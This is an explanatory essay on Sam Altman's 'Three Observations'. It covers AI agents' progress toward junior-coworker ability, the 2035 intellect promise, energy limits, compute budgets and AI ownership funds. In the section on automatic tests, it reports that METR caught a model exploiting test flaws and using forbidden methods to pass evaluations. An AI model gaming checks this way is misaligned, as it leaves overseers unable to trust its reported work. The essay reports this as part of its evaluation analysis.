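# Sam Altman's "Three Observations": AI agents, the 2035 promise, compute budgets and power

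## What does the post say?

*Three Observations* is a short essay on the economics of artificial intelligence and what they mean for society. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published it on his personal blog on 9 February 2025. He makes three claims about the cost and value of AI and uses them to forecast the next decade. He expects AI systems to work as junior colleagues in every kind of office work, prices to shift widely, and machine intelligence to become so cheap that one person could direct as much intellectual capacity as all of humanity had in 2025. He also takes positions on how to share the gains and how to weigh safety against freedom of use.

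OpenAI is the American company that launched the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. It began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Since October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation has controlled a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must advance a stated mission as well as earn money. Altman's essay opens with OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Altman was still chief executive on 1 December 2026, when *The rate of change has really been astonishing* (Moore, 2026) covered his appearance at an Amazon conference.

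The essay came out the day before the AI Action Summit opened in Paris. France Diplomatie's *AI Action Summit* (2025) describes a two-day meeting of heads of state, companies and researchers, co-chaired by France and India, that followed summits at Bletchley Park and in Seoul. Investors were another likely audience. On the day of publication, SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman pledges more openness as OpenAI works toward AGI* (2025) noted that OpenAI was reportedly in talks to raise $40 billion, and that it and its partners had pledged up to $500 billion for data centres through the Stargate project. Share prices had also just fallen sharply over DeepSeek, a Chinese AI start-up. The Decoder's *"Unlimited genius" for all* interpreted the essay partly as reassurance that OpenAI still led and that the spending would continue.

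It is harder to tell whether Altman was writing for himself or for OpenAI. Siegler, in *Observations About Sam Altman's Observations*, thought the post looked like a personal blog post but read like an official one. Altman writes "we" throughout, thanks three OpenAI colleagues for reviewing drafts, and states in a footnote that his use of "AGI" does not reinterpret OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft, its partner and a large shareholder. The head of a company writes this way when he expects people to take his words as the company's. Still, the post does not commit OpenAI to any particular action.

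### The basic terms

Altman calls artificial general intelligence, or AGI, "a weakly defined term" and uses it for "a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields". OpenAI's charter defines it more strictly, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is stricter still, requiring a system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. A system could meet Altman's definition while still needing supervision and failing at a good deal of ordinary work, so his remark that such systems are coming into view is a weaker claim than it would be under the charter's definition.

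An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools. A chatbot asked about a software fault gives an answer, while an agent given the same request opens the files, changes the code, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. Bengio and colleagues' definition also requires that agents pursue goals with little to no human oversight, as does *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Altman, however, expects his agents to need plenty of human direction.

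Compute is the computing power used to train a model or to run it afterwards, which is called inference. A token is the small unit of text that a model reads or writes, and AI companies usually price their models by the token. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives the rule of thumb that 100 tokens make about 75 English words. Some models also generate reasoning tokens that OpenAI does not show as part of the answer, so a model can write more than the user sees.

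Altman uses the word "open-sourcing" but does not say whether he means releasing only a model's weights or more than that. A developer releases a model with open weights when it lets anyone download, run and modify the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Bengio and colleagues use "open source" more strictly, for models whose other essential components, such as code, training data and documentation, are also public, on terms that let people use and change them for any purpose. They add that experts disagree about which components a developer must publish for a model to count as open source.

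### From three premises to a changed economy

Altman first claims that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". He is counting mainly the data and computing power that go into training, plus the computing power that the finished model needs to answer its users. A logarithm rises by equal steps when its input grows by equal factors, so if going from 1 unit of resources to 10 adds one step of intelligence, the next step requires 100 units and the one after that 1,000. He then claims that the price of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and that lower prices lead to much more use. His example is the price per token, which he says dropped about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, in mid-2024. For comparison, he cites Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chips, as a doubling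 every 18 months. Finally, he claims that the social and economic value of "linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential in nature". Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor at every step, and in super-exponential growth that factor keeps increasing.

These premises depend on each other, although Altman lists them separately. Under the logarithm, every equal step of intelligence costs ten times as much as the one before (in the example above), which on its own makes AI look like a bad investment. But if value grows super-exponentially, it multiplies by a rising factor at each step while the cost multiplies by a fixed one, so the value must eventually exceed the cost. Altman leaves out this arithmetic but states the conclusion, that he sees "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future". The falling price spreads the benefit from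 the few firms that can afford to build the most capable models to everybody else, because a capability that is expensive this year would cost a hundredth as much two years later. As Altman says, the rest of the essay depends on all three trends continuing.

His first application is agents. He asks the reader to imagine a software engineering agent that can do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience at a top company can do, on tasks lasting up to a couple of days. It will not have the biggest new ideas, and it will be surprisingly bad at some things. So far this is a description of a useful but unremarkable junior employee. The force of the passage lies in the next move, where Altman multiplies the employee by 1,000, then by a million, and then extends the picture to every field of knowledge work. A firm cannot hire a million junior engineers. It could run a million copies of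 a program, if the price of running one fell far enough, and this is where the cost premise enters the story. (How agents have performed since is the subject of the next section.)

Altman likens AI's economic effect to that of the transistor, a discovery that spread into nearly every product until people stopped thinking about it or the companies that made it. He expects the gains from AI to spread similarly, though unevenly. Some industries would hardly change. Science would speed up, and he thinks this could matter more than everything else. Many goods would become much cheaper, because the costs of intelligence and energy now limit much of production. Luxury goods and things in fixed supply, such as land, could become even more expensive. He predicts new occupations that may not look much like present ones, and he thinks the scarce human contribution will be the judgement to decide what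 to do and the will to persist with it. AGI would give individuals more influence than before.

Altman is less optimistic about how AI's benefits will be distributed. He believes technology tends to improve health and prosperity on average and over the long term, but he sees nothing in it that guarantees more equality. He worries that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up", and that putting it right may take early intervention. He does not explain how the balance would be upset, but he probably means that whoever owns or rents a million cheap agents has less need of employees, who then have less bargaining power. He considers two remedies. Governments or companies might give everyone on Earth a "compute budget", an allotment of AI use, or developers might keep driving down the cost of intelligence until a budget became unnecessary. The second is also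 OpenAI's ordinary business, which is a reason to look closely at whether it would achieve the same result.

Altman's support for wide access also shapes his view of safety. He accepts that there is a trade-off between safety and individual empowerment (people's access to AI and their control over how they use it), and that some safety decisions will be unpopular. But as AGI gets closer, he wants to favour empowerment more. He compares a future in which individuals hold the technology with "the other likely path", in which authoritarian governments use it to control their populations through mass surveillance. If those are the realistic options, restricting access looks like a step towards the worse one. The argument depends on there being no other realistic options, and critics have challenged that assumption.

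### Forecasts, aspirations and policy positions

Altman mixes forecasts, hopes and policy recommendations, often within a paragraph. Events can prove a forecast wrong, but a hope can go unmet without having been wrong, and a policy position is something he can keep or drop. The table sorts his main statements by type and gives the wording that any later test would depend on.

| Kind | Content | Altman's wording | Date given |
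|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Agents come to seem like colleagues | "will eventually feel like virtual co-workers" | None |
| Forecast | Daily life changes little at first | "mostly the same in the short run" | 2025 |
| Forecast | Science accelerates | "will likely be much faster than it is today" | None |
| Forecast | Many goods get cheaper | "will eventually fall dramatically" | None |
| Forecast | Everyone can achieve more than the most impactful person of 2025 | "perhaps everyone on earth will be capable" | "In a decade" |
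| Aspiration | Anyone can direct the intellect of all humanity in 2025 | "should be able to marshall" | 2035 |
| Aspiration | Everyone can call on unlimited genius | "should have access to" | 2035, by context |
| Policy position | More user control and more open-sourcing | "Many of us expect to need to" | None |
| Policy position | A lean towards empowerment over safety limits | "directionally", "trending more towards" | As AGI nears |
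| Policy position | A compute budget for everyone | "We are open to strange-sounding ideas" | None |

Almost none of the forecasts have deadlines. Altman predicts that the coworker agents will arrive "eventually", a forecast that no observation in a given year could refute. He was more definite a month earlier in the post *Reflections*, where he wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" during 2025 and "materially change the output of companies" (Altman, 2025). In February he says only that OpenAI is starting to roll out agents.

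The 2035 sentence gives a date, but the word "should" is ambiguous. It can express an expectation, as in "the train should arrive at noon", or an obligation. The second meaning fits better, because the rest of the sentence is about everyone having access to genius and it comes at the end of a passage on fair distribution. Altman is naming a goal there. He comes closest to predicting the same thing in an earlier sentence that begins "In a decade, perhaps", but that sentence is about what people will accomplish rather than how much intellect they can direct.

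Altman's policy positions are also tentative. He attributes one view to "many of us" rather than to OpenAI, and he is open to a compute budget but does not propose one. Early coverage left out some of the post's qualifications. SiliconANGLE presented the compute budget as part of a plan, and reported the weaknesses of the imagined software agent as weaknesses of AGI in general. The Decoder reported that Altman predicted significant changes as early as 2025, although he thought people would mostly live that year as they had in 2024.

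### What Altman left out

Altman mentions the compute budget in part of one sentence. He gives no size or unit for it, so it could consist of tokens, hours on a chip or money to spend on either. He does not say who would pay, which models the budget would cover, or whether people could sell their share. It is also unclear how the budget would help a worker whose employer has a far larger one.

Altman gives a general direction on safety but no criterion for decisions. He says he never wants to be "reckless", but he doesn't say what level of danger would justify restricting access, how to determine that level, or who should decide. Two people who accepted everything in the essay could still disagree about whether OpenAI should release a particular model's weights.

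Altman also writes little about politics. The Decoder compared the essay with *Machines of Loving Grace*, which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the rival company Anthropic, published in October 2024. Amodei discussed basic income, government intervention and the position of poorer countries at some length, while Altman says little about any of them. The Decoder objected that more intellectual capacity does not benefit the public by itself, since political and economic institutions regularly resist good ideas.

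The largest gap in the post is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct them. Altman uses the phrase "loss of autonomy" to describe citizens under an authoritarian government. Every danger he names comes from people, or from the way an economy divides its gains. OpenAI was certainly aware of the risk from AI systems themselves, because two days before the post, in a statement for the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) had listed the autonomy of models among the four risk areas it tracks, beside cybersecurity, persuasion, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The February post also includes only the second of two steps that Altman suggested in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025: first solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably act on what people collectively want over the long term, and then make superintelligence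 cheap and widely available.

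## Have AI agents become the junior coworkers he described?

In *Three Observations*, Altman imagined an agent that could match an engineer with a few years' experience at most things, on tasks of up to a couple of days. It would need a lot of supervision, its skills would be uneven, and it would have no big new ideas. By late 2026, AI agents could do much of what he had imagined, and sometimes far more, when a task was well defined and a computer could check the result. But on the everyday research work of OpenAI's own staff, they still failed or needed help with most tasks longer than two hours.

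### Experience and task length

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tries to measure something close to Altman's first two conditions. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the time a skilled professional needs to complete it. METR hires people with about five years' relevant experience on average to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to task length. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks rather than the time an agent spends working, and agents typically take much less time than people when they succeed.

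In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that its tasks could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours, or two working days. The best agents seem to have reached Altman's limit, with a 50% chance of success, at about the time METR ran short of tasks hard enough to test them. METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest results, published in November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models were weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding.

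METR's professionals lack the knowledge of a company's projects that an engineer gains in a few years there. They come to each task with little or no context, so METR compares them to new hires and freelancers. The tasks are also tidier than most office work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. An agent with a two-day horizon would therefore resemble a capable engineer in the first week of a job, and it would fail at about half of its two-day projects.

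The time-horizon scale is uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, without METR's assumption that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Difficulty hardly changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, though METR's assumption held up fairly well elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the early gains look less impressive, but not the later ones, which matter more for the couple-of-days tasks Altman described.

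### Work that a colleague would accept

Code can pass every test and still be of little use to the people who maintain it. METR (2025) gave early-2025 agents 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects and found that the agents often wrote working code that nobody could use as it stood, because of thin test coverage, poor formatting or low general quality. Cognition, which makes coding agents, released the benchmark FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026 to measure this. It grades each change on whether a project's maintainer would accept it into the project. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November, the best result in Anthropic's own comparison. That is short of Altman's "most things", although the tasks the benchmark's designers chose may be easier or harder than an engineer's ordinary work.

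Records of what agents do inside a company avoid that problem. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimated how often agents completed tasks from the company's researchers without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October agents succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and on 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave agents over that period. The figures understate the progress if researchers assigned harder work as the agents improved, and overstate it if they learned which jobs suit an agent.

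Altman's remark about uneven skill has held up well. Between August and mid-October, OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs and serves finished models. A manager might reasonably give both jobs to the same junior engineer. Performance is also uneven among tasks of similar length. METR reports that GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model with a horizon of a little over two hours, always solved about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, never solved another third, and solved the rest on some attempts but not others.

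How far benchmarks exaggerate agents' abilities is disputed. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the task lengths at which agents should succeed 80% of the time, as inferred from benchmark scores, with the lengths in OpenAI's internal data. For the same models, the benchmark figure was 33 times as long. For the best models of September, Naam put the benchmark-based figure at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate, which implies that OpenAI's agents were that reliable only on tasks of about 12 minutes. The size of the gap is uncertain because Naam converted scores from a general index of AI capability into task lengths, and critics point out that some of the tasks people delegate may be impossible. Still, an employer who wants a dependable colleague cares more about 80% success than 50%, and on real work agents reach 80% only on much shorter tasks.

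The most impressive case, however, went well past a couple of days of junior work. Bun is a toolkit for running programs written in JavaScript. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), its creator, Jarred Sumner, described moving about 535,000 lines of it from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude. But in a translation like this, unlike in most projects, the old program shows what the new one should do, so a computer can compare the two. Nobody can carefully read nearly 49,000 lines a day, so the supervision must have relied largely on automatic tests.

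### The biggest new ideas

Altman's prediction about ideas has been the least accurate, at least in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which about 10,000 agents had found in 88 hours. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the computer-checked proof shows that they can produce infinite speeds even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, which OpenAI denies having seen. If Buckmaster is right, an important idea may have come from people, but no junior employee could have turned it into a complete proof in four days.

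Altman was writing about software engineering, where choosing what to build matters as much as solving a problem set by someone else. His caution looks better justified when agents have to make such choices. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. But METR rated newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, where models a year earlier had been clearly below it. The essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also reports poor results for the best agents when they have to decide for themselves how to investigate a research question, though it leaves open whether this will hold back the automation of research.

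Part of the explanation is how developers train the models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best when a computer can quickly check whether an attempt succeeded, as it can with a proof or a program. It may take months to find out whether a new research direction is worthwhile.

Agents can speed up research without choosing its direction. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). At OpenAI, high-level planning made up a very small part of what agents wrote between January and August. People there still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue, according to OpenAI's *Research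 acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026).

### Why 1,000 agents are not 1,000 engineers

The Navier–Stokes run resembles Altman's picture of thousands of agents. If all 10,000 agents worked for the whole run, they put in 880,000 hours, or 440 years of work for a person working 2,000 hours a year. The approach was practical because a computer can reject a faulty proof, so people did not have to read every attempt, but most office work has no comparable automatic check.

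Suppose a company gives each of 1,000 agents a separate task that would take a person three hours. At OpenAI's October rate of 46%, they complete 460 tasks unaided, which is 1,380 hours of human work, compared with 3,000 hours for 1,000 engineers who finished all their tasks. Because the company doesn't know in advance which 460 results are good, someone has to check all 1,000. If each check takes 15 minutes (an assumption, and probably a generous one), the checking takes 250 hours, or about six weeks for one full-time engineer. The company still gets five and a half hours of finished work for every hour of checking. If each check took 83 minutes, the checking would take as many hours as the finished work saves. At a success rate of 25%, that would happen at 45 minutes per check.

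With a reliable automatic test for each task, the 250 hours shrink to almost nothing, and the company can run as many agents as it can pay for and has work for. But if the checkers wrongly accept 27 of the other 540 results, one in twenty, and each mistake later takes 40 hours to repair, the repairs take 1,080 hours. That leaves only 50 of the 1,130 hours the company had gained.

Automatic tests are not always reliable either. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model tried to cheat by exploiting flaws in the test or using forbidden methods. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup, and the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts. A company that relies on automatic checks therefore has to watch for agents that pass them without doing the job.

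People also spend time helping agents in the middle of a task. Over the six months before September, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. Much of the remaining effort goes into verification. In a field report by OpenAI and academic partners on eight attempts to modernise ageing research software, much of the work moved from writing code to checking results, according to The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software*.

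The example also assumes 1,000 independent tasks, but large projects rarely come in that form. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because later steps in a 1,000-hour task depend on earlier ones. Agents could in principle divide the work among other agents and manage them. But *I underestimated AI capabilities again* estimates that dividing a six-month software project so cleanly that nobody needs the overall picture might itself take two months, though it says the method might work surprisingly well for many projects.

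For the same reason, running time is a poor measure of a workforce. By mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) points out that this figure counts how long agents ran and does not mean that each researcher had gained three colleagues. Spending is easier to interpret. In October the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000, which few people outside such a company could afford.

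### Do agents complement workers or replace them?

At the Paris summit in February 2025, OpenAI described this as a "design choice": developers could build agents that complement people instead of agents that substitute for them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replied that competition would take the choice away. A company might decide to keep a person involved in everything its agents do. If a rival's agents do the same work without the person and at lower cost, customers will go to the rival, and the first company has to follow or lose its business. On this view only coordination between countries could preserve the choice. (Mowshowitz had wider objections to Altman's essay, chiefly about safety.)

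Mowshowitz's argument is strong wherever an agent alone is cheaper than an agent and a person together, but for much work that was not yet true in 2026. When an agent's success rate is 46%, a company that removes the person loses the tasks the agent can finish only with help, and has nobody to catch the agent's mistakes. The agent's unreliability protects the worker in this case, and developers are trying hard to reduce it. Once agents are reliable, a design choice gives the worker little protection.

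The two sides can also describe the same event differently. The agents complemented the engineer who supervised the Bun rewrite by making that one person far more productive. They also substitute for the team a company would otherwise have hired for such a job. Whether workers gain overall depends on how much more software people want when it becomes this cheap, which a success rate doesn't measure.

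Some evidence from OpenAI suggests that agents are substituting for human labour. In the November report, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents, EconoTimes reported. Attendance also fell during 2026 at the office hours several teams held to help colleagues fix their experiments, and one team stopped holding them. But the headcount question was hypothetical, and the team that stopped its office hours moved on to other improvements. OpenAI was meanwhile hiring more people for safety research, and it maintained that "humans are still central to AI development", according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. A fast-growing AI company is also a poor guide to employment elsewhere, because it can automate a good deal of work and still need more staff.

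Dependence on agents was also growing. In Cheeky Pint's *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026), an October conversation with John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, Altman recalled an outage of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Collison joked that everyone had forgotten how to code. "Not all the way", Altman answered, but the outage had made him wonder what would happen if people could no longer code.

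Change outside the AI companies has come more slowly than Altman expected. In August 2026, he told the podcaster David Senra that his early timeline had been wrong and that society and the economy would need longer to adapt (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*). According to the Chinese summary of the interview in 虎嗅网's *奥特曼最新采访* (2026), Altman thought the software industry would change almost at once when GPT-4 appeared in 2023, but people kept buying from the same companies and using the same tools. He called this inertia a good feature because it makes the transition smoother.

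The admission fits the forecast of little short-run change in *Three Observations* better than it fits his bolder forecast for agents a month earlier.

Altman gave Senra a second explanation. He has Codex but still copies and pastes by hand and handles his email the old way, which he said was because the products are not yet good enough to change his habits. The difference matters for employment forecasts. Workers may have many years to adjust if habit is the main obstacle, but they may have much less time if the products are, since the success rate on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

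## Could a compute budget give everyone the intellect promised for 2035?

Even a perfectly reliable agent helps only the people who can afford to run it. Altman wrote in *Three Observations* that in 2035 everyone might accomplish more than the most impactful person of 2025, and that anyone should be able to direct intellect equal to that of all humanity in 2025. A compute budget could plausibly give each person a capable assistant by then, and perhaps a hundred. But if machines need as much energy as brains do, giving everyone that much intellect at once would take thousands of times as much power as the Earth receives from the sun.

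### Ten years of falling prices

Altman doesn't derive the promise about intellect, but his claim about prices suggests a derivation. If the price of a given level of AI falls tenfold every year, a fixed sum buys ten billion (10^10) times as much after ten years. Someone who could pay for the equivalent of one human mind in 2025 could therefore pay for ten billion in 2035, more than the about 8.2 billion people alive in 2025. Altman may not have reasoned this way, and the match may be a coincidence.

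The calculation works only if prices fall by an average factor of 9.8 a year for ten years. If they fell fivefold a year, the same money would buy about 9.8 million minds, and at the pace of Moore's law it would buy about 100. The calculation also assumes that an ordinary person could already rent a machine equal to one human mind in 2025, but that year's agents fell well short of that.

Electricity is a further limit. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so 8.2 billion brains use 164 gigawatts. The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). That is an average of about 55 gigawatts. If machines were as efficient as brains, giving one user the equivalent of all those brains would take about three times as much electricity as all the world's data centres used in 2025. At 10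 cents per kilowatt-hour, that user's power would cost about $16 million an hour.

Serving 8.2 billion users at once would take 8.2 billion times 164 gigawatts, or about 1.3 × 10^21 watts. That is nearly 8,000 times the power of the sunlight the Earth receives, which is about 1.7 × 10^17 watts.

All this assumes that machines think no more efficiently than brains, that everyone uses their full allowance all the time, and that intellect adds up person by person. The first assumption is the easiest to doubt, because engineers don't face the constraints that brains evolved under. But an equal share of the electricity that data centres used in 2025 is only about 7 watts per person. To run 8.2 billion minds on 7 watts, machines would have to be more than 20 billion times as efficient as the brain.

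Several weaker readings of the promise remain feasible. "Anyone" need not mean everyone at once, so a government could in principle assemble 164 gigawatts and let one person direct it, though Altman had broad distribution in mind. Shared equally, the same power would give each person one extra mind of human ability that never sleeps. Altman's more recent picture lies somewhere in between. In his October 2026 conversation with Collison, as 虎嗅网 summarised it in Chinese, he preferred a trillion AIs slightly above human level, or about 120 per person, to a single superintelligence. At 20 watts each, they would draw 20 terawatts, some 360 times what data centres drew in 2025. Machines a hundred times as efficient as brains would bring this below four times the 2025 figure, which is ambitious for 2035 but no longer absurd.

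The most charitable reading of Altman's promise ignores the number of people and takes him to mean only that anyone could get an answer as good as the best that anybody alive in 2025 could give. Most people's knowledge overlaps with other people's, and nobody has ever put 8.2 billion minds to work on one problem. On this reading, one very capable model might be enough, and energy would hardly matter.

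### Accomplishment needs more than thought

The promise about accomplishment does not depend on a number of minds. Mowshowitz objected to it because, he wrote, the atoms it would take are not available. If an AI designs an excellent railway for someone in 2035, that person will still need steel, land and permission to build it, and so will millions of others with equally good designs. Cheaper AI lets people make more plans that need these things, so they become scarcer relative to demand. Altman partly concedes this when he predicts that land could become much more expensive.

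The objection is weaker for work that needs few materials. In the Cheeky Pint interview, Altman described children of eight or ten making complete video games, and said that a full 3D game could now take ten minutes to make. AI may also ease some physical limits by helping people produce energy and materials more cheaply. But a person's impact depends partly on what everyone else can do, so Altman's promise could come true for what people can make but not for their effect on the world. If a billion people each release a good game, they compete for the same players, and most will have less influence than a successful designer had in 2025.

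### From basic income to a share in AI

Altman first explored distributing the gains from AI as cash. He realised in 2016 that AI could affect jobs, TechSpot reported, and set up an experiment that paid more than 3,000 people between $50 and $1,000 a month. By May 2024, on the *All-In* podcast, he was wondering about "universal basic compute" instead. Everybody would get a share of the computing power of GPT-7, a hypothetical future OpenAI model, and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research. He still thought cash would solve some problems, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People*, but he saw an advantage in people owning part of the system. Business Insider's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income* quoted him as saying, "You own like part of the productivity".

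The "compute budget" of February 2025 was a more cautious version, without the talk of owning or reselling.

He was more specific in July 2025, on the comedian Theo Von's podcast. In This Past Weekend's *#599* (2025), Altman imagined a world that generates 20 quintillion tokens a year (a quintillion is 10^18). The market would distribute 12 quintillion as usual, and 8 billion people would divide the other 8 quintillion equally. They could sell their tokens, or pool them for something like an art project. Altman said each person would get a trillion tokens, but the division gives a billion. He was making up the numbers as he went and called the idea crazy, but the correction means the scheme would offer each person a thousandth of what he said. A billion tokens is roughly 750 million English words, far more than anyone could read, but agents use tokens much faster than people read. According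 to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026), the heaviest user inside OpenAI was consuming about 100 billion a month by June 2026. At that rate, a year's equal share would last about seven hours. A trillion tokens a year would give everyone nearly as much as that user.

In the same conversation, he said he now preferred "universal basic wealth" to universal basic income. He wanted an ownership share in whatever AI creates, not just a monthly cheque. The share would grow over time and make him feel like a participant.

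OpenAI later separated access to AI from ownership. Lehane (2025), the company's head of policy, addressed access in *To get AI right, it should be a right*. His "Right to AI" means that useful, free tools should be widely available, and he compared AI to electricity and clean water. OpenAI's policy paper *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), published in April, covered both access and ownership. The Right to AI would make access affordable and provide training, and a Public Wealth Fund would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Futurism quoted the paper's suggestion that the fund invest in AI companies and other firms that use AI, and perhaps pay the returns directly to citizens.

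Other proposals in the paper concern tax and work. According to OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, governments would shift taxes towards capital and AI-driven gains, and employers would turn higher productivity into better pay, better benefits or shorter hours. Cash support and wage insurance would expand automatically once disruption from AI passed a set threshold. The Decoder also noted proposals for higher capital gains taxes on top earners and trials of a four-day week at full pay.

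The intended recipients had also changed, from everyone on Earth under Altman's compute budget to the citizens of one country under a national fund. Someone in a poor country with no large AI companies would get nothing from an American fund.

### A quota, a share or cash

The simplest compute budget is a fixed number of tokens. Suppose a billion tokens from a model of a given quality sell for $1,000. If the price falls tenfold each year, they sell for $1 after three years. The holder can still do as much work with them as before, but anyone else can buy the same tokens for $1, and selling them would bring in too little to live on. A provider could instead promise tokens from its newest model, which would hold their value better, but nobody can predict what this would cost the provider.

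A fixed share of the world's compute would not lose value in this way. It would grow as companies built more data centres and better chips, and its holder would keep the same position relative to everyone else. But it would start small. The 7 watts in the earlier calculation come from all data centres, including those that run no AI. If people received only the 40% that Altman described to Von, each would get less than 3 watts. Somebody would also have to measure the world's compute and make its owners in dozens of countries hand over part of it, which no institution has the power to do.

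Whether people can sell their allotment matters as much as its size. A family that needs money for rent will probably sell its share to a company. Most compute then goes to the same buyers as it would without the scheme, and the allotment works as an income tied to the price of compute. This income would be valuable if compute became scarce and expensive, because it would rise when a fixed cash grant bought less AI. If selling is forbidden, the family still can't pay the rent and has an AI assistant it may not need.

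Cash of equal value is usually the better gift, since people can spend it on rent, food or AI. Compute would be better if providers were rationing it and money could not buy it. Such rationing is plausible. OpenAI's *The Participation Economy* (2026), written for G20 ministers, warns that if AI is scarce or expensive, society will have to ration intelligence and valuable work will go undone.

An allotment also makes people dependent on its provider, which can change the model, tighten the rules or close an account. Tokens that only OpenAI accepts would resemble the vouchers some employers once paid workers, which could be spent only in the company shop. Lehane proposes that people should be able to take their data and preferences to another service, which would make leaving easier, but only if they could take their tokens too.

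Altman's alternative, cutting prices until nobody needs a budget, avoids most of these problems because everyone benefits as a customer and no agency has to administer anything. He told Von that, in the hopeful version, everyone gets something like GPT-7 free and becomes so productive that it doesn't matter who owns the computers. But while free AI can let a translator work ten times as fast, her clients have it too and may not need to hire her. People can lose the income they would have spent on cheaper goods. Altman told Von that if most of the value went to the owners of the computers, society would need a new economic model to share it. By September 2026 OpenAI was also writing that access alone would not bring broader economic opportunity. Low prices may widen access as much as a compute budget would, but they don't resolve the concern Altman raised in the post about the balance between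 capital and labour.

### Can everyone own a piece?

The case for ownership is that if machines do more of the work, income moves from wages to the people who "own the robots", as Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* puts it, so spreading the ownership spreads the income. A fund also pays in money, which people can spend on rent, and it can invest in many firms instead of tying people to one provider.

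The fund's payments would depend on who contributes to it. OpenAI discussed donating up to 5% of its equity to the US government to help start the fund, though Free Press Journal reported in July 2026 that the two sides had not agreed on final terms. For every $1 trillion that OpenAI is worth, 5% comes to $50 billion, or about $147 for each of some 340 million Americans. At a 4% return, that pays about $6 a year. Altman wanted every leading AI company to do the same, and if these companies were worth $10 trillion together, the payment would be about $60 a year. *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* argues that either the success is hype or 5% of it is far too little to cover the damage. The figures support the claim that 5% is too little, unless the companies become many times more valuable or the fund also receives tax revenue.

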